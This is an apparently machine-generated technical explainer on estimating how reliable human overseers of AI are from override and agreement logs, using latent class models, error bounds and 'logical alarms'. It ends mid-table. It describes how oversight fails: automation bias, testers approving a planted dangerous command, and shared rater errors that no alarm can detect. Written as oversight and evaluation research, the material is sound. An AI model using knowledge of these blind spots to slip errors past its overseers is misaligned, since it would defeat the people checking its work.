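# Estimating how reliable human overseers are from their patterns of disagreement with AI

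## What an override log contains and what must be estimated from it

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential decisions often assign a person, called an *overseer*, to review the system's output and accept or change it. For example, a content reviewer confirms or reverses an AI's verdict on a post, a doctor heeds or dismisses a drug alert, and a judge follows or departs from a risk score. An *override* is a decision that replaces the AI's output, and an *acceptance* lets it stand. Most organisations log these decisions and soon have thousands of them, but they seldom know whether the overseer or the AI was right. They therefore have to estimate how reliable overseers are without knowing the correct decisions. The statistical tools for this come mostly from medicine, where researchers in the 1970s had the same problem with doctors and diagnostic tests.

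The estimate matters because having a human overseer does not guarantee effective oversight. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention and skill needed to check it. If they are right, an overseer who was reliable last year may not be reliable now.

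### The record

On a platform where an AI labels posts harmful or harmless and a reviewer makes the final decision, one row of the log holds the post (or a pointer to it), the AI's verdict, the reviewer's decision, the reviewer's identity and the time she took. Logs designed with regulators in mind have similar fields. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists as mandatory the AI system's identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and risk flags. The list does not include the correct answer, which in most deployments nobody could supply when the decision was logged.

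Overseers do more than accept or override an AI's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision. An escalation is neither an override nor an acceptance, and a radiologist who rewrites one sentence of an AI-drafted report has partly accepted and partly overridden it. Analysts have to decide how to code such cases before estimating anything from the log. The harmful/harmless case avoids this problem because the only way to change one verdict is to give the other.

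The correct answer to a case is its *ground truth*. An organisation can sometimes obtain a *verified label*, an answer reliable enough to treat as ground truth. A senior panel may rule on the post, a later event may settle the matter, or somebody may plant a case they built to have a known answer. These methods all take money or time, so most rows never get a verified label.

### Measuring the AI and the overseer

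Suppose a panel did adjudicate 1,000 posts and found 100 of them harmful. The *base rate*, the share of cases that are truly positive, is then 10%. Set against the panel's answers, the AI's verdicts might look like this:

| | AI: harmful | AI: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 30 | 870 | 900 |

This is a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a rater gives each answer for each true answer. A *rater* is a human or AI that gives a verdict on a case. The AI's *sensitivity*, the share of positive cases it calls positive, is 80/100, or 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of negative cases it calls negative, is 870/900, or about 97%. It makes 20 + 30 = 50 errors, so its overall accuracy is 95%. This makes the AI look better than it is, because a program that labelled every post harmless would be 90% accurate at this base rate.

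We need a different pair of numbers to assess an overseer who makes the final decision, because her job is to find the AI's mistakes. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that she overrides. The *false override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they justify intervening. If the signal is an AI error, the catch rate is the hit rate and the false override rate is the false alarm rate.

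### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate can be computed directly from a log, but it is a poor measure of a reviewer's diligence. Suppose an AI misjudges 50 of 1,000 posts, and reviewers A and B each check all 1,000 and override 60 verdicts. A is right in 40 of her overrides, so she corrects 40 of the AI's errors but introduces 20 new ones, leaving 30 errors in total. B is right in only 5, which leaves 45 of the AI's errors and adds 55 new ones, for a total of 100.

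| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 60/1,000 = 6% | 60/1,000 = 6% |
| Catch rate | 40/50 = 80% | 5/50 = 10% |
| False override rate | 20/950 = 2.1% | 55/950 = 5.8% |
| Errors left | 10 + 20 = 30 | 45 + 55 = 100 |

With no reviewer at all the platform would have had 50 errors. A cuts them to 30 and B doubles them.

The direction of the overrides may not help either. Suppose the AI labels 110 posts "harmful" and 890 "harmless". A overrides 29 of the "harmful" labels, 24 of them correctly, and 31 of the "harmless" labels, 16 of them correctly. B overrides the same number of each, but is correct on only 3 of the "harmful" labels and 2 of the "harmless" ones. The two logs still have the same count for every combination of AI label and reviewer decision.

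Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Yet the two groups overrode it at similar rates for defendants who looked similar on paper. To tell the groups apart, Angelova and colleagues needed to know who missed a court date or was rearrested, but those outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released. They estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating across judges, who received cases more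 or less at random. The split between the groups therefore depends partly on that extrapolation, though it held up under several versions of it.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before it acts, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Careful users facing mostly safe commands could produce that figure, and so could people clicking without reading. Anthropic measured the catch rate in a separate test by planting one dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This catch rate may not carry over to developers guarding their own projects, because it comes from paid testers in a test environment and from a company making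 the case for replacing such prompts with an automated check.

A high override rate does not mean that overseers are vigilant. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors in one hospital system overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Reviewers checked the records for 289 overrides and judged 85 of them (29.4%) appropriate. This review gives only the share of overrides that were right. Calculating the catch rate, the share of wrong alerts that doctors overrode, also requires the number of wrong alerts they accepted.

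One shortcut is to treat the overseer's decision as the truth and score the AI against it. Hui and Walter (1980) noted in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when the physician's diagnosis is the standard. On the platform, the shortcut would attribute 60 errors to the AI under either reviewer, but under B, 55 of them would be B's own mistakes.

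### Accuracy from agreement

The alternative is to treat every rater, including the overseer, as fallible and to look at who agrees with whom. Suppose three reviewers label the same posts without conferring. If one of them tosses a coin, her verdicts will match the others' only as often as expected by chance. If the other two match each other far more often than that, the likely explanation is that both can tell, imperfectly, whether a post is harmful. More accurate raters agree with each other more often, so we can estimate raters' accuracy from their patterns of agreement.

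The raw percentage of agreement is not enough on its own. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of these methods, point out that the usual agreement indices change with the base rate even when nobody's error rates do. A *latent class model* takes the base rate into account. In this model, each post belongs to an unobserved ("latent") class, harmful or harmless, and each rater has some probability of saying "harmful" for posts in each class. Fitting the model means finding the class sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the verdicts in the log. However, the analyst chooses the class labels. If every reviewer misreads the content policy in the same way, the class labeled "harmful" may correspond to the posts that count as harmful under that misreading.

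Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating each doctor's error rate from patient records, even when the patient's true response is unavailable. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. A year later, Hui and Walter applied a similar method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using people from a school district and patients from a sanatorium. Their estimates of how often each test missed the disease were close to figures from 362 patients with tuberculosis proved by bacterial culture, which is decent evidence that the idea can work.

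The method spread from medicine to crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label the same data and some are careless. Later models also accounted for the difficulty of each item, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recounts. The raters are now often AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the Dawid-Skene model to a panel of AI judges, much as its inventors fitted it to anaesthetists.

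The *Dawid-Skene model* gives each rater a confusion matrix and assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error doesn't change the probability of another's. Suppose the AI misses 20% of harmful posts and a reviewer working alone misses 10%. Under conditional independence, both miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of them. But if some posts use coded slang that fools both the AI and the reviewer, both might miss 8%. Raters have *correlated errors* when they make errors on the same cases more often than conditional independence predicts. Hui and Walter thought the assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but an AI and a reviewer read the same words, so the bases of their judgments are much more closely related.

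When people share mistakes, the model usually overestimates their accuracy, because its accuracy estimates rise with agreement. It can also underestimate the accuracy of someone who doesn't share those mistakes. Walter and Irwig fitted the model to three readers' verdicts on the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, and it estimated the second reader's miss rate at 36%, against 24% and 25% for the others. The second reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig noted that the data would also fit if the other two shared their errors.

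A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Reviewers A and B had identical counts, and another ten years of identical counts would not help tell their catch rates apart, so the catch rate is not identifiable from that log alone. The analyst then needs another kind of data or a further assumption, or has to report *bounds*, the range of values consistent with the log.

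### What the overseer had seen

Two logs with the same columns can mean different things, depending on what the overseer knew when she decided and how the case came to her.

In a blind review, the overseer gives her verdict without seeing the AI's, and the analyst finds the disagreements afterwards. This setup is the closest to the anaesthetists example. Her verdict is based on the post alone, so her sensitivity and specificity reflect her own judgement, without the AI's influence. Her errors can still correlate with the AI's because some posts are hard for both, but the AI's verdict doesn't cause them.

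More often the AI's answer is already on the screen, as it was for the bail judges and the Claude Code testers. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are then more likely to agree with it than if they had formed a view first. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested scores, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong. An acceptance in such a log may therefore reflect careful agreement or little thought. Reviewers A and B violate the Dawid-Skene assumption because their verdicts depend on the AI's even when the truth is held fixed. Among harmful posts, A correctly labels 75 of the 80 that the AI flagged (94%), but only 16 of the 20 that it missed (80%). B correctly labels 54 of the 80 (68%) and 2 of the 20 (10%). No single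 sensitivity describes either reviewer.

Some systems send only some cases to a person. If the platform sends reviewers only the 110 posts that the AI labelled harmful, no reviewer sees the 20 harmful posts it missed. A flawless reviewer would correct all 30 errors among the posts she saw but still catch only 60% of the AI's 50 errors. Her sample is also unrepresentative, since 80 of the 110 posts (73%) are harmful, compared with 10% on the whole platform. The same thing happens in medical testing when only patients with an abnormal first result get a second test. Walter and Irwig found such designs generally inadequate for a first assessment of the tests, because each new test adds two unknown error rates, while its results on the selected patients add only one independent number from which to estimate them.

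## Working out what one overseer and one AI can reveal

Suppose a platform has every post judged twice, once by its AI and once by a single reviewer who does not see the AI's verdict. After 1,000 posts the record fits in four cells:

| | Reviewer: harmful | Reviewer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| AI: harmful | 410 | 90 |
| AI: harmless | 90 | 410 |

The two agree on 820 posts, or 82%. Few platforms have this many harmful posts, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic short.

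### Five unknowns and three numbers

This table depends on five quantities: the base rate, the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. It supplies only three independent numbers, because its four cells must total 1,000.

Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, writes out the equations for two classifiers, and they are the same for a classifier and a person. Call the base rate p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp. Under conditional independence, the expected share of posts that both raters call harmful is

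p × Se(AI) × Se(reviewer) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Sp(reviewer))

The first term counts harmful posts that both raters catch, and the second counts harmless posts that both wrongly flag. The other three cells have the same form. The four cells give three independent equations in five unknowns. Dropping conditional independence adds two more unknowns: how often the raters err together on harmful posts, and how often they do on harmless posts.

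Outside help with some of the unknowns may still not be enough. Suppose somebody tells the analyst that exactly half the posts are harmful, and that each rater is equally accurate on harmful and harmless posts. Only the two accuracies are now unknown. But the table has also become symmetrical, so its one informative number is the agreement rate, which equals the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Many pairs of accuracies give 82%:

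| AI's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 81.3% | 0.7% | 82% |
| 100% | 82% | 82% | 0% | 82% |

The accuracies are not identifiable from this table, because all three rows give the same expected counts of 410, 90, 90 and 410. The accuracies can also be swapped, so that the reviewer is perfect and the AI is right 82% of the time. Even two raters who are each wrong 90% of the time would produce this table, and only the assumption that raters beat chance rules them out. Without the hint about the base rate, there are more solutions, such as 40% of posts being harmful and both raters having a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of about 83%.

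### What disagreement alone establishes

When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. We can therefore bound their error rates without assuming that their errors are independent. Let d be the share of posts on which the AI and the reviewer disagree. Each disagreement is an error by one of them, so their error rates must sum to at least d. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so agreements add equally to both error rates. Any difference between the rates therefore comes from the disagreements and cannot exceed d. In the table above, d is 18%, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 9% of posts.

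The bounds are more informative when one of the error rates is known. Suppose the AI's error rate is 5% and the disagreement rate d is 8%. In 1,000 posts, the AI makes 50 errors and the reviewer disagrees with it 80 times. Let s be the number of those 50 errors that the reviewer also makes.

- She disagrees with the AI on its other 50 − s errors, and there she is right.
- The remaining 80 − (50 − s) = 30 + s disagreements are her own errors.
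- Adding the s shared errors, she makes 30 + 2s errors in all.

Since s can be anything from 0 to 50, she makes between 30 and 130 errors, and her error rate is between 3% and 13%.

If the reviewer would override the AI wherever she disagrees with it, she would catch 50 − s of its 50 errors, which could be any number from none to all of them. Knowing the AI's error rate therefore narrows her overall error rate to a ten-point range but does not narrow the share of the AI's errors she would catch.

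Assuming conditional independence would settle the reviewer's accuracy, but at the favorable end of the possible range. If each rater is again equally accurate on both kinds of post, the assumption implies fewer than two shared errors in 1,000 posts, and the reviewer has an error rate of 3.3% and a catch rate of 97%. The same log is also consistent with her sharing half of the AI's errors, which would make her error rate 8% and her catch rate 50%.

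A low disagreement rate limits the share of the AI's errors that the overseer can have caught. If an AI is wrong on 5% of 1,000 posts and a reviewer disagrees with it on 2%, the reviewer cannot have caught more than 20 of its 50 errors, or 40%. This limit follows from counting alone, so it also holds for ordinary override logs, in which the overseer saw the AI's answer first. For the same reason, the overseer's and the AI's error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate in these logs too. When doctors in one hospital system overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, either the doctors or the alerts must have been wrong at least 39% of the time.

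### When the AI's error rates are known

An organisation that tested its AI on adjudicated posts before deployment may know its sensitivity and specificity separately. Medical researchers are in a similar position when they compare a new test with an established "reference" test that is imperfect but well studied. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest ranges that such data can support if the two tests' errors may depend on each other in any way. (Bounds of this kind also exist for larger panels of raters.)

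The first step is to recover the base rate, and the second is to work out how the disagreements could divide between the two raters. In one of Obradović's examples, recast as 1,000 posts, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 500 posts. If p is the base rate of harmful posts, the flagged share is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this to 0.5 gives p = 0.5, so 500 posts are harmful. The AI must have caught 450 of them, missed 50 and flagged 50 harmless ones.

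Now suppose the reviewer clears 50 posts that the AI flagged and flags 50 that it cleared. At best, these are the AI's 100 mistakes, and she made none. At worst, the AI was right about all of them, and she caught 400 of the 500 harmful posts, a sensitivity of 80%. Her specificity is then also 80%. Her sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together because she flagged 500 posts in total, so each additional harmful post among them means one fewer harmless post. She therefore can't have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%, although each figure is possible by itself.

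Obradović narrows the range by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference makes a mistake, the other test is at least as likely to repeat it as to avoid it. In the example, the reviewer would then correct at most half of the AI's mistakes of each kind, and the top of the range would fall from 100% to 90%. The assumption is plausible for two tests that use the same nasal swab, but for an overseer it means assuming a catch rate of 50% or less, and the catch rate is what the organisation wants to find out.

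The bounds can be narrow in practice. Obradović applied them to a trial of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, in which the reference was a laboratory PCR test:

- PCR was positive for 117 of 460 people with symptoms. Obradović assumed that PCR misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives, so 117/0.9 = 130 people were infected.
- The rapid test detected 99 of the 117. It was positive for only 5 people whom PCR had cleared, so it found at most 5 of the 13 infections that PCR missed.
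- Its sensitivity was therefore between 99/130 and 104/130, or 76% to 80%.

Treating PCR as the truth gives 99/117, or 84.6%, which lies outside the range. The range depends on the 90% figure for PCR, which comes from studies that make their own assumptions. When the reference's error rates are known only roughly, Obradović combines the ranges for all the values those rates might take.

An overseer's log can be much less informative. Reviewers A and B each overrode 29 of their AI's 110 "harmful" labels and 31 of its 890 "harmless" ones. Suppose the organisation knows that 30 of the "harmful" labels and 20 of the "harmless" ones were wrong, but not which. Between 0 and 29 of the overridden "harmful" labels could have been wrong, and between 0 and 20 of the overridden "harmless" ones. The organisation can therefore conclude only that each reviewer caught between 0 and 49 of the AI's 50 errors,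 although A caught 40 and B caught 5.

### Logical alarms

If nobody knows the AI's error rates either, an organisation can still ask a narrower question: could both raters possibly be as good as it requires? Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, turn that question into a test that uses only the raters' verdicts. It works as follows:

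1. List every possible answer key, described only by how many cases have each true label.
2. For each key, work out which numbers of correct answers each rater could have. A rater cannot be right about a label more often than the key contains it, or more often than the rater gave it.
3. Check whether both raters could reach the required accuracy on every label.
4. Raise the alarm if no key allows it.

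In their worked example, language models grade another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large called 27 answers incorrect and 254 correct, while GPT-4 Turbo called 234 incorrect and 47 correct. To pass, a grader had to be right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. For Mistral to pass, the answer key can mark at most 53 answers incorrect, because 27 is more than half of 53 but not of 54. For GPT-4 Turbo to pass, the key can mark at most 93 correct. Those limits add up to 146 answers, fewer than the 281 graded, so no key lets both pass and the alarm goes off.

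The alarm proves that at least one grader failed, but not which one. In this case the true answers were available, and they show that both failed. Mistral spotted only 26 of 237 incorrect answers (11%), and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of 44 correct ones (48%). A third grader, Claude Haiku, met the requirement. Pairing it with Mistral sets off no alarm, because both would pass if 50 of the answers were incorrect. An organisation with only those two graders would have had no warning that Mistral was failing.

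*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to three labels, using 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. In this benchmark, graders say which of two chatbots gave the better answer or declare a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and a majority vote of the benchmark's authors. One chose model A 5 times, model B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other's counts were 4, 18 and 3. There are 351 possible keys, and many of them rule out a pass. If model A had won all 25 comparisons, for instance, the first grader would be right in only 5. If the key had 8 wins for A, 9 for B and 8 ties, the second grader could be right on at most 3 of the 8 ties.

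Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no key lets both graders exceed 50% on every label. A follow-up paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), states that any requirement above 46% would set off the alarm. The counts contradict both claims. If the second grader's verdicts are used as the key, that grader is perfect, and the first is right on 3 of 4 wins for A (75%), 10 of 18 wins for B (56%) and all 3 ties. Both graders therefore exceed 50% on every label, so a 50% requirement should not set off the alarm.

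It should go off only when the requirement rises above two thirds. At 70%, for example, the key can contain at most 5 wins for A, because one grader chose A only 4 times and 4 out of 6 is below 70%. By the same reasoning, it can contain at most 14 wins for B and 4 ties. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so no key lets both graders pass. At two thirds, a key with 6 wins for A, 15 wins for B and 4 ties lets both pass.

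The corrected result makes the alarm look weaker. Corrada-Emmanuel also had an answer key based on the votes of human experts, with 4 wins for A, 14 for B and 7 ties. By that key, the first grader got only 1 of the 4 wins for A right, and the second got only 1 of the 7 ties right. Both graders were well below 50% accuracy on at least one label, but an alarm set at 50% would not have detected this.

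This version is weak partly because it uses each grader's totals and ignores which items they disagreed on. Two graders with identical totals could disagree on every item without setting it off. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stronger version that uses the paired verdicts and would detect this disagreement. No version can detect graders who agree on a wrong answer, because an answer key that matches their shared verdicts makes them both perfect. The alarm therefore can't catch the mistake if coded slang fools both the AI and the reviewer.

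The alarm would seldom go off for a typical overseer and AI anyway. Two raters who are each wrong 10% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases, so if an organisation requires 90% overall accuracy from both, the alarm goes off only when they disagree on more than 20%. The method is worth running because it takes little effort and makes no assumption about correlated errors, but the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that the overseer is doing well.

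### Bringing in outside information

To get a single figure instead of a range, an analyst has to add information. It can come from a third rater or, as in Hui and Walter's design, from a second group of cases with a different base rate. With only one table from two raters, it has to come from outside the table.

Evans supplements the counts of agreement and disagreement with information from earlier tests. In his example, two machine-learning classifiers, AdaBoost and a support vector machine, label 150 new cases. Both label 40 cases positive and 100 negative. AdaBoost alone labels 3 positive, and the support vector machine alone labels 7 positive. Evans uses a Bayesian model, which starts from *priors* that describe how plausible each value was before the data came in. His priors centre every sensitivity and specificity on about 83%, each with the weight of 24 imaginary cases, and leave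 the base rate open. The model then estimates AdaBoost's sensitivity at 90%.

The table alone does not determine that figure. It fits perfectly if AdaBoost makes no errors, and equally well if the support vector machine makes none, in which case AdaBoost's sensitivity is 40/47, or 85%. The estimate lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the priors. Those priors come from the classifiers' performance on older data, even though the exercise was done for fear that the data had since changed. The reported uncertainty is also too small. Evans gives the base rate a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, but it would be about 3.7 points even if all 150 true answers were known.

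Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) fitted the Dawid-Skene model to two raters on a much larger scale in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*. They collected 35,278 code comments in which programmers mention using AI. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super, sorted the comments into six kinds of task plus a "false positive" label. The two models gave the same label to 23,497 comments (67%). They also classified how the AI had contributed, and agreed on 20,139 comments (57%).

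More labels make the shortage worse. With seven labels, each rater's confusion matrix has seven rows of six free numbers, or 42 unknowns. Two raters have 84, and the shares of the seven classes add six more, making 90. But the table of paired verdicts has 49 cells, and so only 48 free numbers. The other question had five labels, which gives 44 unknowns and 24 free numbers in the table.

Two additions let the fit produce an answer anyway. The first was a prior that gave the right answer four times the weight of any particular wrong one. It was worth only five imaginary cases per row, so it mainly ruled out solutions in which the raters do worse than chance. The second was a set of 400 hand-labelled comments, which provided the starting values. The fitting procedure improves an initial guess in rounds until the fit stops getting better, so when many solutions fit equally well, the starting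 values determine which one it returns. In the 82% example, runs that start at 90% and 90%, or at 95% and 85.6%, stay where they started.

Comparing the 400 verified labels directly with each classifier's answers could have given both confusion matrices without a latent class model. The estimates for rare classes would have been rough, though. Only 16 of the 500 hand-labelled comments concerned documentation, so the 400 would have included about 13 such comments.

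Al Mujahid and colleagues held back the remaining 100 hand-labelled comments to check the model's combined labels. These scored 0.70 against the human labels for the kind of task and 0.81 for the AI's contribution, on a scale that discounts chance agreement and where 1 is perfect agreement. The two human annotators had scored 0.76 and 0.66 with each other before discussing their differences, so the combined labels did about as well as a second person. This supports the labels but does not test the estimated error rates of either classifier.

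The class shares give more reason for doubt. People put 20 of the 500 comments (4%) under "code enhancement", while the fitted model put 4,039 of 27,581 there (15%). For bug fixing, the human share was 5% and the model's was 1.4%. The 500 were a random sample from the same collection, apart from a somewhat different mix of programming languages, so their shares should be within a few points of the whole. Al Mujahid and colleagues read the higher enhancement figure as a sign that programmers also use AI to improve existing code, but a likelier explanation is that both classifiers tend to choose "enhancement" where a person would choose another label. When they do so on the same comments, their agreement makes the label look more certain.

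## Adding a third rater or a second group of cases

Many combinations of accuracies can fit a single table of two raters' verdicts. Under conditional independence, two classical ways to narrow them down are to have a third rater judge the same cases or to have the same two raters judge a second group of cases with a different base rate. In both, the raters must reach their verdicts without seeing each other's.

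### Three raters

An AI and a reviewer who agree on 82% of posts could both be 90% accurate, or the AI could be 95% accurate and the reviewer 85.6%. Suppose a second reviewer, who is 80% accurate, labels the same posts. If the AI and the first reviewer are equally accurate, she will agree with each of them on 74% of posts. If the AI is more accurate, she will agree with it on 77% of posts and with the first reviewer on only 71%. Her accuracy is also unknown, but it can be estimated from the same data.

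Assume for now that each rater is equally accurate on harmful and harmless posts. Two raters with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a product:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

A rater's edge over a coin toss is 2a − 1, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Three raters form three pairs, and each pair gives one product of their edges.

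| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer and AI | 81.5% | 0.63 |
| Overseer and second reviewer | 71% | 0.42 |
| AI and second reviewer | 77% | 0.54 |

Multiplying the two products that include one rater's edge and dividing by the third cancels the other two raters' edges and leaves the square of hers.

- Overseer: √(0.63 × 0.42 / 0.54) = 0.7, so her accuracy is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 85%.
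- AI: √(0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42) = 0.9, or 95%.
- Second reviewer: √(0.42 × 0.54 / 0.63) = 0.6, or 80%.

Under the assumptions made so far, the overseer is right on 85% of the AI's errors and wrong on 15% of its correct verdicts. If she overrode the AI whenever she disagreed with it, then in 2,000 posts she would correct 85 of its 100 errors and overturn 285 of its 1,900 correct verdicts. The final decisions would be wrong three times as often as the AI's, even though she would catch 85% of its errors.

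With 1,000 posts, the standard error of the estimate of the overseer's accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points. Adjudicating all 1,000 would reduce it only to 1.1, so if the assumptions hold, the unadjudicated posts give about as much precision as 620 adjudicated ones. This precision depends heavily on the second reviewer's accuracy. If it were only 55%, the standard error would be about 6 points, because the estimate would then depend on the ratio of two numbers close to zero.

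### Separate sensitivity and specificity

Most raters are better at one kind of case than the other. Allowing for this makes seven unknowns: the base rate, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven free numbers. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solved the seven equations, so an analyst can do the calculation by hand. Suppose three raters judge 10,000 posts:

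| Flagged as harmful by | Posts |
|---|---|
| Overseer | 2,400 |
| AI | 2,600 |
| Second reviewer | 2,200 |
| Overseer and AI | 1,520 |
| Overseer and second reviewer | 1,200 |
| AI and second reviewer | 1,340 |
| All three | 1,016 |

1. For each pair, find how far their joint flags exceed what unrelated verdicts would produce. The overseer flags 24% of posts and the AI 26%, so unrelated verdicts would coincide on 0.24 × 0.26 = 6.24%. They coincide on 15.2%, an excess of 0.0896. The excess is 0.0672 for the two reviewers and 0.0768 for the AI and the second reviewer.
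2. Combine the excesses as before. For the overseer, √(0.0896 × 0.0672 / 0.0768) = 0.28.
3. Find the three-way excess. Writing p₁₂ for the share that raters 1 and 2 both flag, and so on, it is p₁₂₃ − p₁₂p₃ − p₁₃p₂ − p₂₃p₁ + 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.0323. Dividing by the square root of the product of the three pairwise excesses gives V = 1.5.
4. The base rate is ½ − V/(2√(4 + V²)) = ½ − 1.5/5 = 20%.
5. The overseer's sensitivity is 0.24 + 0.28 × √(0.8/0.2) = 80%. Her false positive rate is 0.24 − 0.28 × √(0.2/0.8) = 10%, so her specificity is 90%.

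The same steps give 90% and 90% for the AI, and 70% and 90% for the second reviewer. (The working paper misprints two of the formulas, but these versions reproduce its results.)

Pepe and Janes had no intuitive explanation for why the base rate depends on V alone. One explanation is that V equals the skewness of the true answers, which is exactly 1.5 when 20% of them are "yes". The raters' independent errors don't change V because they shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

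Three raters give seven numbers for estimating seven unknowns, which leaves none for testing conditional independence. Pepe and Janes had data on three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true status was known. The tests shared errors, and the formulas estimated the first test's sensitivity at 84% when it was really 66%. In an earlier version of their paper, they cautioned strongly against using the method with only three tests. In the journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they instead ask for a careful justification of whatever the analyst assumes about dependence.

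### The mirror image

The table of 10,000 posts has a second solution that fits just as well, in which 80% of posts are harmful and the overseer has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 20%. This solution swaps the labels of the two hidden classes, so every rater who was mostly right becomes mostly wrong. Statisticians call this *label switching*. The simpler calculation also has a second solution, with accuracies of 15%, 5% and 20%. More data cannot rule out either of these alternative solutions.

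As with two raters, only the assumption that raters beat chance can rule out the solution with the labels switched. Hui and Walter suggested assuming this for the established test alone, so that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. One such rater is enough, because switching the labels reverses every rater at once. The requirement is mild, since a reviewer who catches only 10% of harmful posts still meets it if she wrongly flags fewer than 10% of harmless ones. The assumption is less safe for posts written to fool reviewers, where most raters could be worse than chance.

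*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) derives an equivalent pair of solutions using only algebra, treating the counts as exact facts about one batch of cases. The paper contrasts this with the common practice of using the majority vote as the answer key. On the 10,000 posts above, a majority-vote key would give the overseer a sensitivity of 84% instead of 80%, because her mistakes are counted as correct whenever one other rater makes the same mistake.

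The gap can be far wider with weaker raters. For Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, three small neural networks labelled 20,000 US census records as employed or not. The counts give these results for the rarer label:

| | Truth | Algebraic solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records with the label | 10% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| Network 1's sensitivity | 50% | 49% | 49% |
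| Network 2's sensitivity | 60% | 61% | 82% |
| Network 3's sensitivity | 69% | 75% | 85% |

The algebraic solution is clearly better, though it is still off by 6 points for the third network, even with error correlations of only about 0.02. Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes treating an irrational square root in the base-rate formula as an alarm that the raters' errors were not independent. An irrational root does show that the errors were not exactly uncorrelated within the batch, but chance produces small correlations in almost any batch, even between raters with nothing in common, so this alarm would go off nearly every time. An impossible estimate, such as a sensitivity well above 100%, is a more useful warning.

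### Two groups of cases

Hui and Walter kept to two raters and added a second group of cases. Each group's table has three free numbers, so two groups give six. If each rater's error rates are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns (four error rates and two base rates). The base rates have to differ, because otherwise the second table only repeats the first. A platform could use user-reported posts as one group and a random sample of posts as the other.

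The two skin tests in their tuberculosis study were the Mantoux, then the standard, and the newer Tine:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
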